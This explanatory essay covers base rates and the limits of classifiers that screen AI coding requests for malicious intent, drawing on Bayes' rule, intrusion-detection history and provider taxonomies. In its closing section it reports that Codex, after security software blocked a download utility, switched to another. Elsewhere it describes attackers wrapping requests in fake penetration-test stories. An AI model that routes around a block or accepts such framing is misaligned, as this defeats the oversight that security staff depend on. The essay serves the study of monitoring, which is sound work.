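# Base rates and the limits of screening coding requests for malicious intent

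## How rare misuse makes most alarms false

An AI coding assistant is a large language model with tools that let it read and change a user's files and run commands. The skills that find and repair software flaws also help people exploit them, so the companies that run these assistants screen requests for people seeking help with cyberattacks. They use misuse classifiers, which are automated systems, usually smaller AI models, that read requests and flag any that look dangerous. Nearly all users are ordinary developers, and when attacks are rare enough, most alarms will be false even if the classifier seldom makes a mistake.

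OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one such system. A fast model first decides whether the material concerns cybersecurity. A slower model then sorts the cybersecurity material into categories, from low-risk dual use (work that serves attackers and defenders alike) to plainly harmful actions. The system reads the user's prompts and the assistant's tool calls and outputs. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes similarly broad checks, which also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A classifier produces a score or a category, and the provider decides which of these count as a flag.

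When a request is flagged, the provider may only log the flag, refuse the request, or send it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's apps use a fallback by default when a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. OpenAI also adds up flags for each account, passes some high-risk cases to human reviewers, and may warn a user, restrict access, or suspend or ban the account.

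### Counting a month of requests

Suppose that an assistant has 100,000 accounts and that each sends 1,000 requests in a month. Attackers hold 100 of the accounts, and each attacker sends 100 malicious requests among 900 harmless ones. That makes 100 million requests, of which 10,000 are malicious. All of these figures are assumptions, picked for round arithmetic. Suppose further that the classifier catches 80% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. The month then looks like this:

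| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 99,990 | 107,990 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 99,890,010 | 99,892,010 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

Every term needed to judge a screening system comes from this table.

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of requests that are malicious: 10,000 in 100 million, or 0.01%.
- Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of malicious requests that the classifier flags: 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%.
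- The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that the classifier flags: 99,990 of 99,990,000, or 0.1%. Specificity is one minus this.
- The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: about 0.108%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged requests that are malicious: 8,000 of 107,990, or 7.4%.
- The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate: here 80% over 0.1%, or 800.

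Recall and the false positive rate each use one column, while precision uses a row that includes both, so precision also depends on how much of the traffic is malicious. More than twelve in thirteen flags this month are wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one benign request in a thousand. That low rate is easy to misread as meaning that a flag is almost certainly right.

To interpret a prevalence figure, readers also need to know whether it counts requests or accounts. One request in 10,000 is malicious, but one account in 1,000 is, so prevalence is ten times as high when counted by account.

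### Bayes' rule and the odds

To get a general formula, take each group of flags as a share of all traffic. The true flags make up recall × prevalence. The false flags make up false positive rate × (1 − prevalence), since 1 − prevalence is the benign share. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

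This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Holding recall at 80% and changing only the false positive rate gives the following for the example month:

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 999,900 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 99,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 9,999 | 44% |
| about 0.008% | 8,000 | about 8,000 | 50% |
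| about 0.0009% | 8,000 | about 900 | 90% |

For nine in ten flags to be correct, the classifier can wrongly flag only about one benign request in 110,000. Improving recall helps little. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision from 7.4% to 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate while keeping recall at 80% would increase precision to 13.8%.

The same rule is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives:

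precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

The odds of malice after a flag equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the example month, the odds before any flag are 1 to 9,999. A likelihood ratio of 800 raises them to 800 to 9,999, or about 1 to 12.5. The likelihood ratio would have to be about 10,000 for even odds and about 90,000 for 90% precision.

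Those numbers are very large compared with those of published detectors. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, calculates that if 8% of queries are malicious, only 44% of flags would be correct. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 9, which would give a precision below 0.1% in the example month. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of scholarly citations, reports that if 2% of entries are bad, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct and 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's are, although Gemini catches fewer of the bad entries. The corresponding likelihood ratios are roughly 2 and 5. Neither ratio depends on prevalence, so Gemini's flags are more likely to be correct than GPT-5.1's at any given base rate, but whether they are correct often enough to act on depends on the base rate.

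### A ceiling on precision

The denominator of Bayes' rule is simply the flag rate, so the formula shortens to precision = recall × prevalence / flag rate. Recall cannot exceed one. It follows that

precision ≤ prevalence / flag rate

The intuition is easy to check by counting. If a classifier flags one request in 100 and only one in 10,000 is malicious, there are 100 flags for every malicious request, and at most one flag in 100 can be right. No improvement in the model changes this unless it also lowers the flag rate. The bound is handy for outsiders, because a company may publish how often its safeguards trigger without publishing their error rates. (When the flag rate is below the prevalence, the bound exceeds one and is no help.)

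Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic put fallback on Fable 5 at under 5% of sessions. This figure covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, so it should be compared with the share of sessions with malicious intent in any of those fields. The true flag rate could be close to 5%, or it could be 1%. If one in 1,000 sessions were malicious, at most 2% of flagged sessions could be malicious at the higher rate, and at most 10% at the lower rate.

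Low precision of this kind is partly a choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are likely benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for this model than for any earlier one. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that flags benign requests even more often in routine coding and debugging. The provider intended many of these blocks, but they are still false alarms if the question is whether the person behind the request means harm.

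### Why the usual scores look better

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless here. The classifier in the first table is 99.9% accurate. A classifier that never flagged anything would catch no misuse, yet it would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 10,000 malicious requests.

Researchers often prefer to summarize a classifier by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold for a flag moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious request higher than a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recall is calculated only from malicious requests and the false positive rate only from benign ones, so the curve stays the same whether attacks are half the traffic or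 a millionth of it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that summaries based on precision, unlike ROC summaries, depend on prevalence.

A second problem with the area under the ROC curve is that it weights all false positive rates equally. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, only rates around 0.01% or lower are of much use, and they make up a ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis. Suppose a classifier catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 0.1%, and catches everything from there on. Its area would be a nearly perfect 0.999, but its precision in the example month could never exceed about 9%.

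Real detectors show the same gap. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors of AI agents that have obeyed an attacker's planted instructions. They audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied this share. One of their own detectors had an area under the curve of 0.879, with a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. On their test pool, about half of it attacks, those rates give a precision of 80%. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, precision would be 7.6%, or twelve false alerts for every true one. If they made up 0.1%, it would be 0.4%.

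Abbasi and colleagues also found that the detector's precision at 2% prevalence was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary ones, and 3.9% if all of them were "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false positive rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the population it screens. A rate measured on people building web shops may be a poor guide to the same classifier's rate on security researchers, whose honest work looks like an attack.

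Precision at low prevalence is often calculated with the formula, using rates measured on a sample where positives are more common. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, directly measured the fall in precision for phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. They drew hundreds of test sets with different shares of phishing and set each classifier to catch 90% of it. The best classifier had a precision of 97% when 24% of pages were phishing, 54% at 1%, and 9% at 0.05%. These results all fit a false positive rate between 0.5% and 0.8%, so the classifier distinguished phishing from legitimate pages about equally well at each share. Resampled test pages are not live traffic, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the formula fails in practice.

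### Axelsson's argument

Psychologists had studied the underlying mistake, the base-rate fallacy, for decades before it reached computer security. People commit it when they judge how likely something is from the evidence in front of them and neglect how common it is. Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, brought the idea into computing through his work on intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems, "contrary to what has previously been thought".

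Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, 2000) explains the fallacy with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson says surprised him too.

He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. The site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. If the system flags every intrusive record and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the others, 66% of alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusive records, that share falls to 58%. If it instead analyzes the records in 100,000 batches of ten and wrongly flags one batch in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false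 alarms a day and at most two true ones. Only about 2% of alarms are then genuine, and he expected people to stop caring about them at that rate.

That last step depends on human behavior rather than on Bayes' rule, and Axelsson had only indirect evidence for it. No one had tested how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded from these that most people would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

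The absence of an alarm looks far more reliable than an alarm, and he thought this was the same fallacy in reverse. In the example month, only one unflagged request in 50,000 is malicious, even though the classifier misses a fifth of the attacks. That rate is low mostly because malicious requests are rare to begin with, and the classifier lowers it very little.

Axelsson compared three sets of published results for systems of the day with his target of 70% recall at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Systems that flag any unusual behavior fell far short of it. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only about one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would be genuine. Some others, including the best of the systems that match known patterns of attack, came near the target. He doubted that those results would carry over to real networks, because one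 of the main evaluations had used simulated traffic and its detectors did much worse on attacks they had not seen.

Later researchers accepted the problem and looked for ways to manage it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly while ignoring alarms makes the system pointless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them.

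Axelsson's conclusion was more careful than its reputation suggests. He argued that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognize attacks, and that the false positive rate should be judged against the expected number of intrusions. But he wrote that proving such systems could never meet that standard would take as much work as proving that they could. He said he chose ten log records as the unit for convenience. His base rate was a guess, which he called subjective, and he asked for someone to measure it.

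## How common malicious coding requests are

No one appears to have published the measurement that Axelsson asked for in the case of AI coding assistants. Providers report how many accounts they ban and describe some notable attackers, and researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of real coding sessions, but these sources don't show what share of requests are malicious. They support only a rough range, from about one request in a million to one in 1,000, and most of that range is based on assumptions.

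### Banned accounts and threat reports

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the largest published number, 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but this number is also the least useful. It covers bans for any breach of the company's terms, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve. There is no separate figure for cyberattacks, and no total number of accounts from which to calculate a rate.

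The number of banned accounts also varies too much to reflect only changes in the number of attackers. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million for the second half. The eightfold rise to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or a sweep of automatically created accounts. Appeals do not reveal how many bans were mistaken. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 11% of appeals, but it received only one appeal for every 29 bans. The users who did not appeal will include innocent people who gave up and guilty ones who opened a new account.

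*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a narrower but more informative count. It analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found these accounts, so the count leaves out attackers whom nobody caught. It also leaves out cyber bans without enough detail to map onto a standard catalog of attack techniques. The 832 would be about 1 in 12,000 accounts if 10 million used Claude that year, and about 1 in 120,000 if 100 million did, but both totals are assumptions. The paper also counts 13,873 "actions", but these are attack techniques drawn from a summary of each account, so they can't be used to work out how many requests were malicious.

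Threat reports help even less, because they are meant to describe cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of over 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can include any number of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation, in which case each provider sees only part of it.

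### Usage studies and public logs

Providers can also study their traffic directly. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model summarizes conversations and software then groups them by similarity, so that analysts can see patterns without reading the chats. They ran it on a million conversations from Anthropic's free and Pro plans, excluding business customers and people who connect their own software to the model through its programming interface (API). Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations, both there and in two public chat collections. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot determine what a user intends and is not useful for identifying rare behavior. It is therefore poorly suited to counting malicious coding requests.

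Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more relevant to coding agents. It covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file) from the company's API, nearly half of them for software engineering. A language model scored each action for risk, and one of the highest-scoring groups consisted of backdoors for stealing API keys, disguised as ordinary features. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests of AI models. Counting every apparent attack as malicious would therefore overstate how common malicious requests are.

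Public logs of coding sessions, by contrast, would probably understate misuse even if someone labelled every session, because people planning a break-in are unlikely to publish the transcript. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from public repositories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from that collection, whose developers had opted in, with 14,789 from chat histories that developers had left in public repositories. *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions, but it covers only popular repositories, and nearly all of its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

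General chat logs are skewed in other ways. Heavy users dominate *WildChat*, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and nobody knows who they are, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). *LMSYS-Chat*, the other public collection that Tamkin and colleagues examined, has more conversations in which people test a model's limits, which could make misuse look more common than it is.

### Requests, sessions and accounts

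In the example month, one account in 1,000 is malicious but only one request in 10,000, because the attackers send mostly harmless requests. Real attackers may behave differently. If each of the 100 attackers sent 1,000 requests, all malicious, one request in 1,000 would be malicious. If each ran an automated agent that sent 10,000 malicious requests, about one request in 100 would be malicious, ten times the share of accounts that are. That last case is realistic, because in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself.

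The rate of malicious requests also depends on whether one counts sessions, prompts or tool calls. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected contain about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls each on average. Suppose that one session in 1,000 includes a single malicious prompt, which leads to a single harmful tool call. Prevalence is then 1 in 1,000 by session, about 1 in 13,000 by prompt and about 1 in 110,000 by tool call. Anyone comparing two published rates has to convert them to the same unit first, which is sometimes impossible. For example, Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

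Some abuse is visible in only one of these units. Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Malicious requests can also come from a victim's account. One attacker in the September 2026 cases stole a company's AI API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

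### Prevalence within security work

Malicious coding requests are probably concentrated in security-related traffic. Suppose that 1% of requests in the example month concern security, and that these include 90% of the malicious requests. Then 9,000 of the 1 million security requests are malicious. That rate, 0.9%, is 90 times the overall rate. The prevalence of malicious requests in any category equals the overall prevalence multiplied by the category's share of malicious requests and divided by its share of all requests.

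There is little published evidence for this concentration, and the closest figure is for a product rather than a topic. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a fifth of all accounts used Claude Code, attackers would be four times as common there as among Anthropic's users in general. The true ratio could be lower, though, if coding agents tend to leave the kind of detailed record that got accounts into the study.

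A higher base rate in security work does not by itself make flags more reliable. If all the flags in the example month fell on security requests, 8,000 would still be right and 99,990 wrong, so precision would still be 7.4%. The false positive rate within security work would be about 10%, a hundred times the rate for all traffic. Applying a likelihood ratio measured on ordinary coding to the 0.9% prevalence in security work would therefore greatly overstate the classifier's precision.

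### Why counting flags does not work

In the example month, a provider that measured misuse by counting flags would get 107,990, almost eleven times the true number of malicious requests. In practice, providers also flag many legitimate requests on purpose. Anthropic aims to block penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, on Claude Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Other flags are mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged security-related programming questions, résumé advice and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures.

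Raw flags can mislead, as a case from biology shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used a model to search those chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams.

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the fact that flags come from two groups:

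flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The formula starts with the flag rate and subtracts the false positive rate, which is the share of requests that would be flagged if nobody were malicious. It then scales up what is left to allow for missed attacks. In the example month this gives (0.10799% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is correct.

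The formula works here only because the example supplies the exact error rates. If the provider's tests had put the false positive rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.0225%, more than double the truth. If they had put it at 0.11%, the estimate would be −0.0025%, which is impossible. The classifier would produce 100,000 flags even with no attackers, and the 10,000 malicious requests add only about 8,000 more. A small change in what ordinary developers are working on could add as many.

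This problem usually arises when the false positive rate exceeds the true prevalence, here by a factor of ten. To estimate prevalence to within a quarter of its value, the provider would need to know the false positive rate to within 2% of its value. Measuring it that precisely would take about 9.6 million requests known to be benign. The provider could not just take these from live traffic, because it does not know which of those requests are malicious. Errors in recall affect the estimate less. If true recall were 40% instead of 80%, the estimate would be half the real figure but still the right order of magnitude.

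### How large a sample would have to be

The direct method is to draw requests at random and have experts label them. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this takes a very large sample:

| Requests labelled | Malicious requests expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% chance of finding none |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% chance of finding none |
| 154,000 | 15 | Estimate within about 50% of the truth |
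| 960,000 | 96 | Estimate within about 20% |
| 3.8 million | 384 | Estimate within about 10% |

The last three rows use the conventional 95% confidence level. Labelling 960,000 requests at one minute each would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Sampling accounts instead would give the same precision with a tenth as many samples, since one account in 1,000 is malicious, but each account has 1,000 requests to read.

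The experts would also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly called one benign request in 1,000 malicious, the sample of 960,000 would contain about 960 false positives and 96 real cases. Even that error rate would be hard to achieve, because intent is often hard to judge from a request. Language models could label the requests cheaply (Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81), but their labels would also contain errors and need the same correction.

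A provider can estimate the minimum number of malicious requests with much less work by labelling a random sample of flagged requests. In the example month, 1,000 flagged requests would include about 74 malicious ones. Allowing for chance, the provider would estimate that between about 6,300 and 9,700 of all flagged requests were malicious, without needing to know the false positive rate. This estimate leaves out the malicious requests that the classifier missed. They make up only one in 50,000 unflagged requests, so finding them by random sampling is even harder than finding malicious requests in a random sample of all requests.

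### A range for prevalence

Without such a study, the best available starting point is the count of 832 accounts. Turning it into a prevalence takes three assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned for cyber misuse and analyzed by Guru and colleagues | 832 in a year | Measured, but incomplete |
| Accounts using Claude that year | 10 million to 100 million | Assumed |
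| Malicious accounts for each one in the published count | 1 to 100 | Assumed |
| Prevalence by account | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | Calculated and rounded |
| Prevalence by request, relative to prevalence by account | One tenth | Assumed, as in the example month |
| Prevalence by request | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Calculated and rounded |

The top of the range assumes a hundredfold undercount, which would mean about 83,000 malicious accounts. That is about 4% of the number of accounts Anthropic banned for all reasons in 2025, so it is high but not absurd. A few attackers running automated agents could push the malicious share of requests above the range, and the share within security work could be much higher than any of these figures.

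The example month's rates, 1 account in 1,000 and 1 request in 10,000, are within the range but are not measurements. That month's classifier would have a precision of about 0.08% at the bottom of the range for requests and 44% at the top. Even if misuse were ten times as common as in the example month, most flags would still be false.

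## What a coding request reveals about intent

The precision figures so far count a flag as correct only if the requester intends harm. Coding classifiers rarely try to detect that intent directly. A provider can build a classifier to detect whether a request concerns security, falls into a restricted category, or comes from someone who intends harm. A classifier that does one of these very well can still do another poorly.

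OpenAI uses two monitoring models, a fast one that identifies the topic and a slower one that identifies the category. The company considers intent later, when deciding whether to sanction an account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it may act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation.

The example month shows how far apart these targets can be. Its classifier flagged 107,990 requests, of which 8,000 were malicious. Suppose that those 107,990 are exactly the requests that fall into a restricted category, and that 1 million requests concern security. The same flags then score very differently:

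| Question | Requests where the answer is yes | Flags that are right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the request concern security? | 1,000,000 | 107,990 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Is it in a restricted category? | 107,990 | 107,990 | 100% | 100% |
| Does its author mean harm? | 10,000 | 8,000 | 7.4% | 80% |

Under the provider's rules, this classifier has made no mistakes. A penetration tester who asks for an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, is requesting something the provider restricts, so the flag is correct even though the tester is innocent. All 99,990 false alarms about intent are of this kind. The provider could remove them only by changing the rule or learning more about its users, not through better engineering. The 2,000 malicious requests that got through aren't errors under the rules either, because those attackers asked for something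 permitted, such as help with an ordinary bug.

Precision differs partly because the three groups differ in size, with security requests a hundred times as common as malicious ones here. It also differs because a request usually reveals its topic and category but often not its intent.

OpenAI tested its slower model on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by category, so the resulting precision measures how well the model applies the policy. That may be enough for a provider deciding whether to withhold an exploit, but to decide whether to ban someone, the provider needs to know what share of flagged users are attackers, which the test did not estimate.

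### The companies' categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; evading antivirus software; moving stolen data off its owner's devices; writing or debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; gaining extra privileges on a system; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block for now |
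| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; responding to an incident; reverse engineering malware | Allow |

Even requests in the top row can come from people without malicious intent. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including evasion and data exfiltration. It prohibits them anyway because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. More generally, it puts a technique in this row if attackers would gain far more from it than defenders.

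Anthropic writes that legitimate high-risk dual-use work differs from harmful work in its context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Its blocks on low-risk requests are part of a deliberate safety margin.

One of the boundaries depends on what other models can do, not on the user. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor has released a better model. These classifiers also do not cover some kinds of harmful intent, such as scams and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics.

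The taxonomy OpenAI published with GPT-5.3-Codex has three main classes. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly support an attack. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and vulnerability searches by AI agents, as long as these stop short of stealing data, deploying malware or causing damage. Harmful actions are unauthorized or destructive acts against other people's systems. OpenAI's policy also bars dual-use work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", so the same scan can be allowed or forbidden depending on whether it was authorized.

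The two schemes mostly agree, but Anthropic classes reverse engineering of malware as benign, while OpenAI lists it among the uses that its program for vetted users supports. OpenAI also allows people to lead searches for vulnerabilities in code, but restricts long searches that an agent runs by itself. A researcher with the same honest purpose throughout could be flagged by one company and not the other, or flagged only after handing the job to an agent.

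For both companies, much depends on authorization, which is an agreement between a tester and the owner of a system. A user can claim in a request to have such an agreement but cannot prove it there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of test tasks that ask for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. GPT-6 Astra completes 2.4% of them under ordinary safeguards and 92% in Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted defenders. The model is the same in both cases, but OpenAI knows more about the user in Daybreak Blue.

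### A ceiling that better models cannot raise

No classifier that reads only the text of a request can tell an attacker from a tester if the text leaves out what distinguishes them.

1. A classifier that reads only the request has to treat identical requests alike. If a penetration tester and an intruder send the same words, it has no basis for flagging one and not the other.
2. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the author is malicious equal the odds before reading the text multiplied by the text's likelihood ratio. That ratio is the share of malicious requests that consist of this text, divided by the share of benign requests that do.
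3. Both shares depend on what people send. A better model can estimate the ratio more accurately, but it cannot change it.
4. The likelihood ratio of a classifier's flags is an average of the ratios of all the texts it flags, weighted by how often benign users send each one. It can never exceed the highest of those ratios. The best possible classifier would rank texts by their ratios and flag from the top down until it reached the recall it needed.

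Suppose the example month's benign accounts include 1,000 penetration testers. Each tester and each of the 100 attackers asks five times, in the same words, for a working exploit for a particular flaw in a server program. The attackers send 500 of these requests, or 5% of the month's 10,000 malicious requests. The testers send 5,000, or about 0.005% of the 99.99 million benign ones. The text's likelihood ratio is 5% divided by 0.005%, or about 1,000.

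That is higher than the 800 of the classifier in the first section, but only 500 of the 5,500 requests are malicious. If a provider flags all 5,500, its precision is 9.1%, and replacing the classifier with a far more intelligent model doesn't change that.

That ratio of 1,000 reflects only the difference between people who do security work and everyone else. Attackers and testers send the text equally often, so the ratio between them is 1 and their odds stay at 100 to 1,000. If each attacker sent it ten times as often as each tester, the odds would be even and precision would rise to 50%.

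People seldom send the same words, but the argument holds as long as the differences in wording reveal nothing about permission. Attackers can also choose their words. A claim of authorization is evidence of innocence only while attackers don't bother to make it, and making it takes almost no effort. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) brings together prompt collections including ASTRA, whose 1,995 malicious requests include plausible stories about penetration tests, compliance audits and security research. If attackers learn to tell such stories as often as testers tell true ones, the stories won't help distinguish between them.

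### What the surrounding record adds

Real classifiers can use much more than the text of one request, including the conversation so far, the files in the user's repository and the commands that the assistant runs. This changes the ceiling, because the extra information can distinguish between requests that look the same from their text alone.

Suppose the classifier in the example also has data on what happens after each request. The assistant aims the exploit at a live outside system in 80% of the attackers' cases and 10% of the testers' cases, while the other testers try it on a copy. A provider that flags only the requests followed by a live attack gets 400 malicious ones and 500 benign ones, so precision rises from 9.1% to 44%. The extra evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8. Reaching 90% precision would take a ratio of 90, such as evidence found in 90% of the attackers' cases and 1%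 of the testers'. Such evidence may exist for some kinds of attack. But the testers' 500 requests that led to an attack on a live system, with its owner's permission, left much the same record as the intruders' requests, so the precision of even a better model using that record would still be limited, though the limit would be higher than with the requests alone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, calls the problem a "skill issue" and says safeguards are a net gain for security if classifiers discriminate well enough between use cases. As he describes the theory, knowing about a weakness is only part of an attack, so a provider that stops people from combining the parts leaves attackers to do much of the work themselves, while defenders can still find and fix their flaws. This is a good argument for better classifiers, because finding a flaw and chaining exploits are different tasks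 that a classifier can learn to tell apart. However, it doesn't help when an attacker and a defender are doing the same task.

Direct evidence shows that an assistant's actions can reveal harm that isn't apparent from the request alone. For *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,200 requests for harmful cyber work, each describing a series of apparently legitimate operations with no explicit sign of bad intent. A group of language models checked that the requests would still produce something harmful. The researchers then gave the requests to nine AI coding agents. Checking each step an agent took caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the prompt, although a "non-trivial fraction" still got through. Having the model work through its likely actions and their consequences in advance achieved a meaningful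 part of that improvement without running anything. Results varied widely between areas of cybersecurity.

All of those requests were harmful by design, so the detection rates on them measure recall. They don't measure how many penetration testers the same step-by-step check would stop. The models that validated the requests judged what the resulting code could do, and an honest tester might have sent many of the same requests. Xu and colleagues improved the detection of dangerous work, but detecting that work still doesn't establish whether the person requesting it is malicious.

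Commands are also becoming weaker evidence as more people use coding agents. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, covers a week of alerts in June 2026 from its intrusion-detection software on Windows machines running AI coding agents. By number of machines, 56% of the blocked activity triggered rules about access to stored passwords and other credentials. The rule behind the largest share of these blocks detects programs that decrypt credentials saved in a browser, which a popular add-on for coding agents does to automate browsing. Another rule, written more than five years ago to catch disguised commands, fired because agents format theirs similarly.

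In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site using a Windows utility that intruders often abuse, and security software blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to a second such utility, which the software also blocked. Changing tools after a block used to be good evidence of a live human attacker, but Sophos observes that harmless agents now do it routinely.

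If a rule used to fire in one ordinary session in 10,000, and coding agents raise that to one in 1,000, its likelihood ratio falls to a tenth of what it was, even if the rule catches intruders as often as before. How far this has gone is unknown, because Sophos gives each rule's share of the alerts but not the share of agent sessions that triggered an alert. Sophos describes the shift as not yet large. The Hacker News, a security news site, cautions that the data cover one vendor's customers for one week.

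A further difficulty in the Codex case is that the agent chose those utilities without prompting. Tool calls partly reflect the model's habits, which are the same whoever is using it. The Hacker News reports that such actions now come from harmless agents, agents run by attackers, and agents that outsiders have hijacked with planted instructions. In a hijacked session, the user is the victim of the malicious action.

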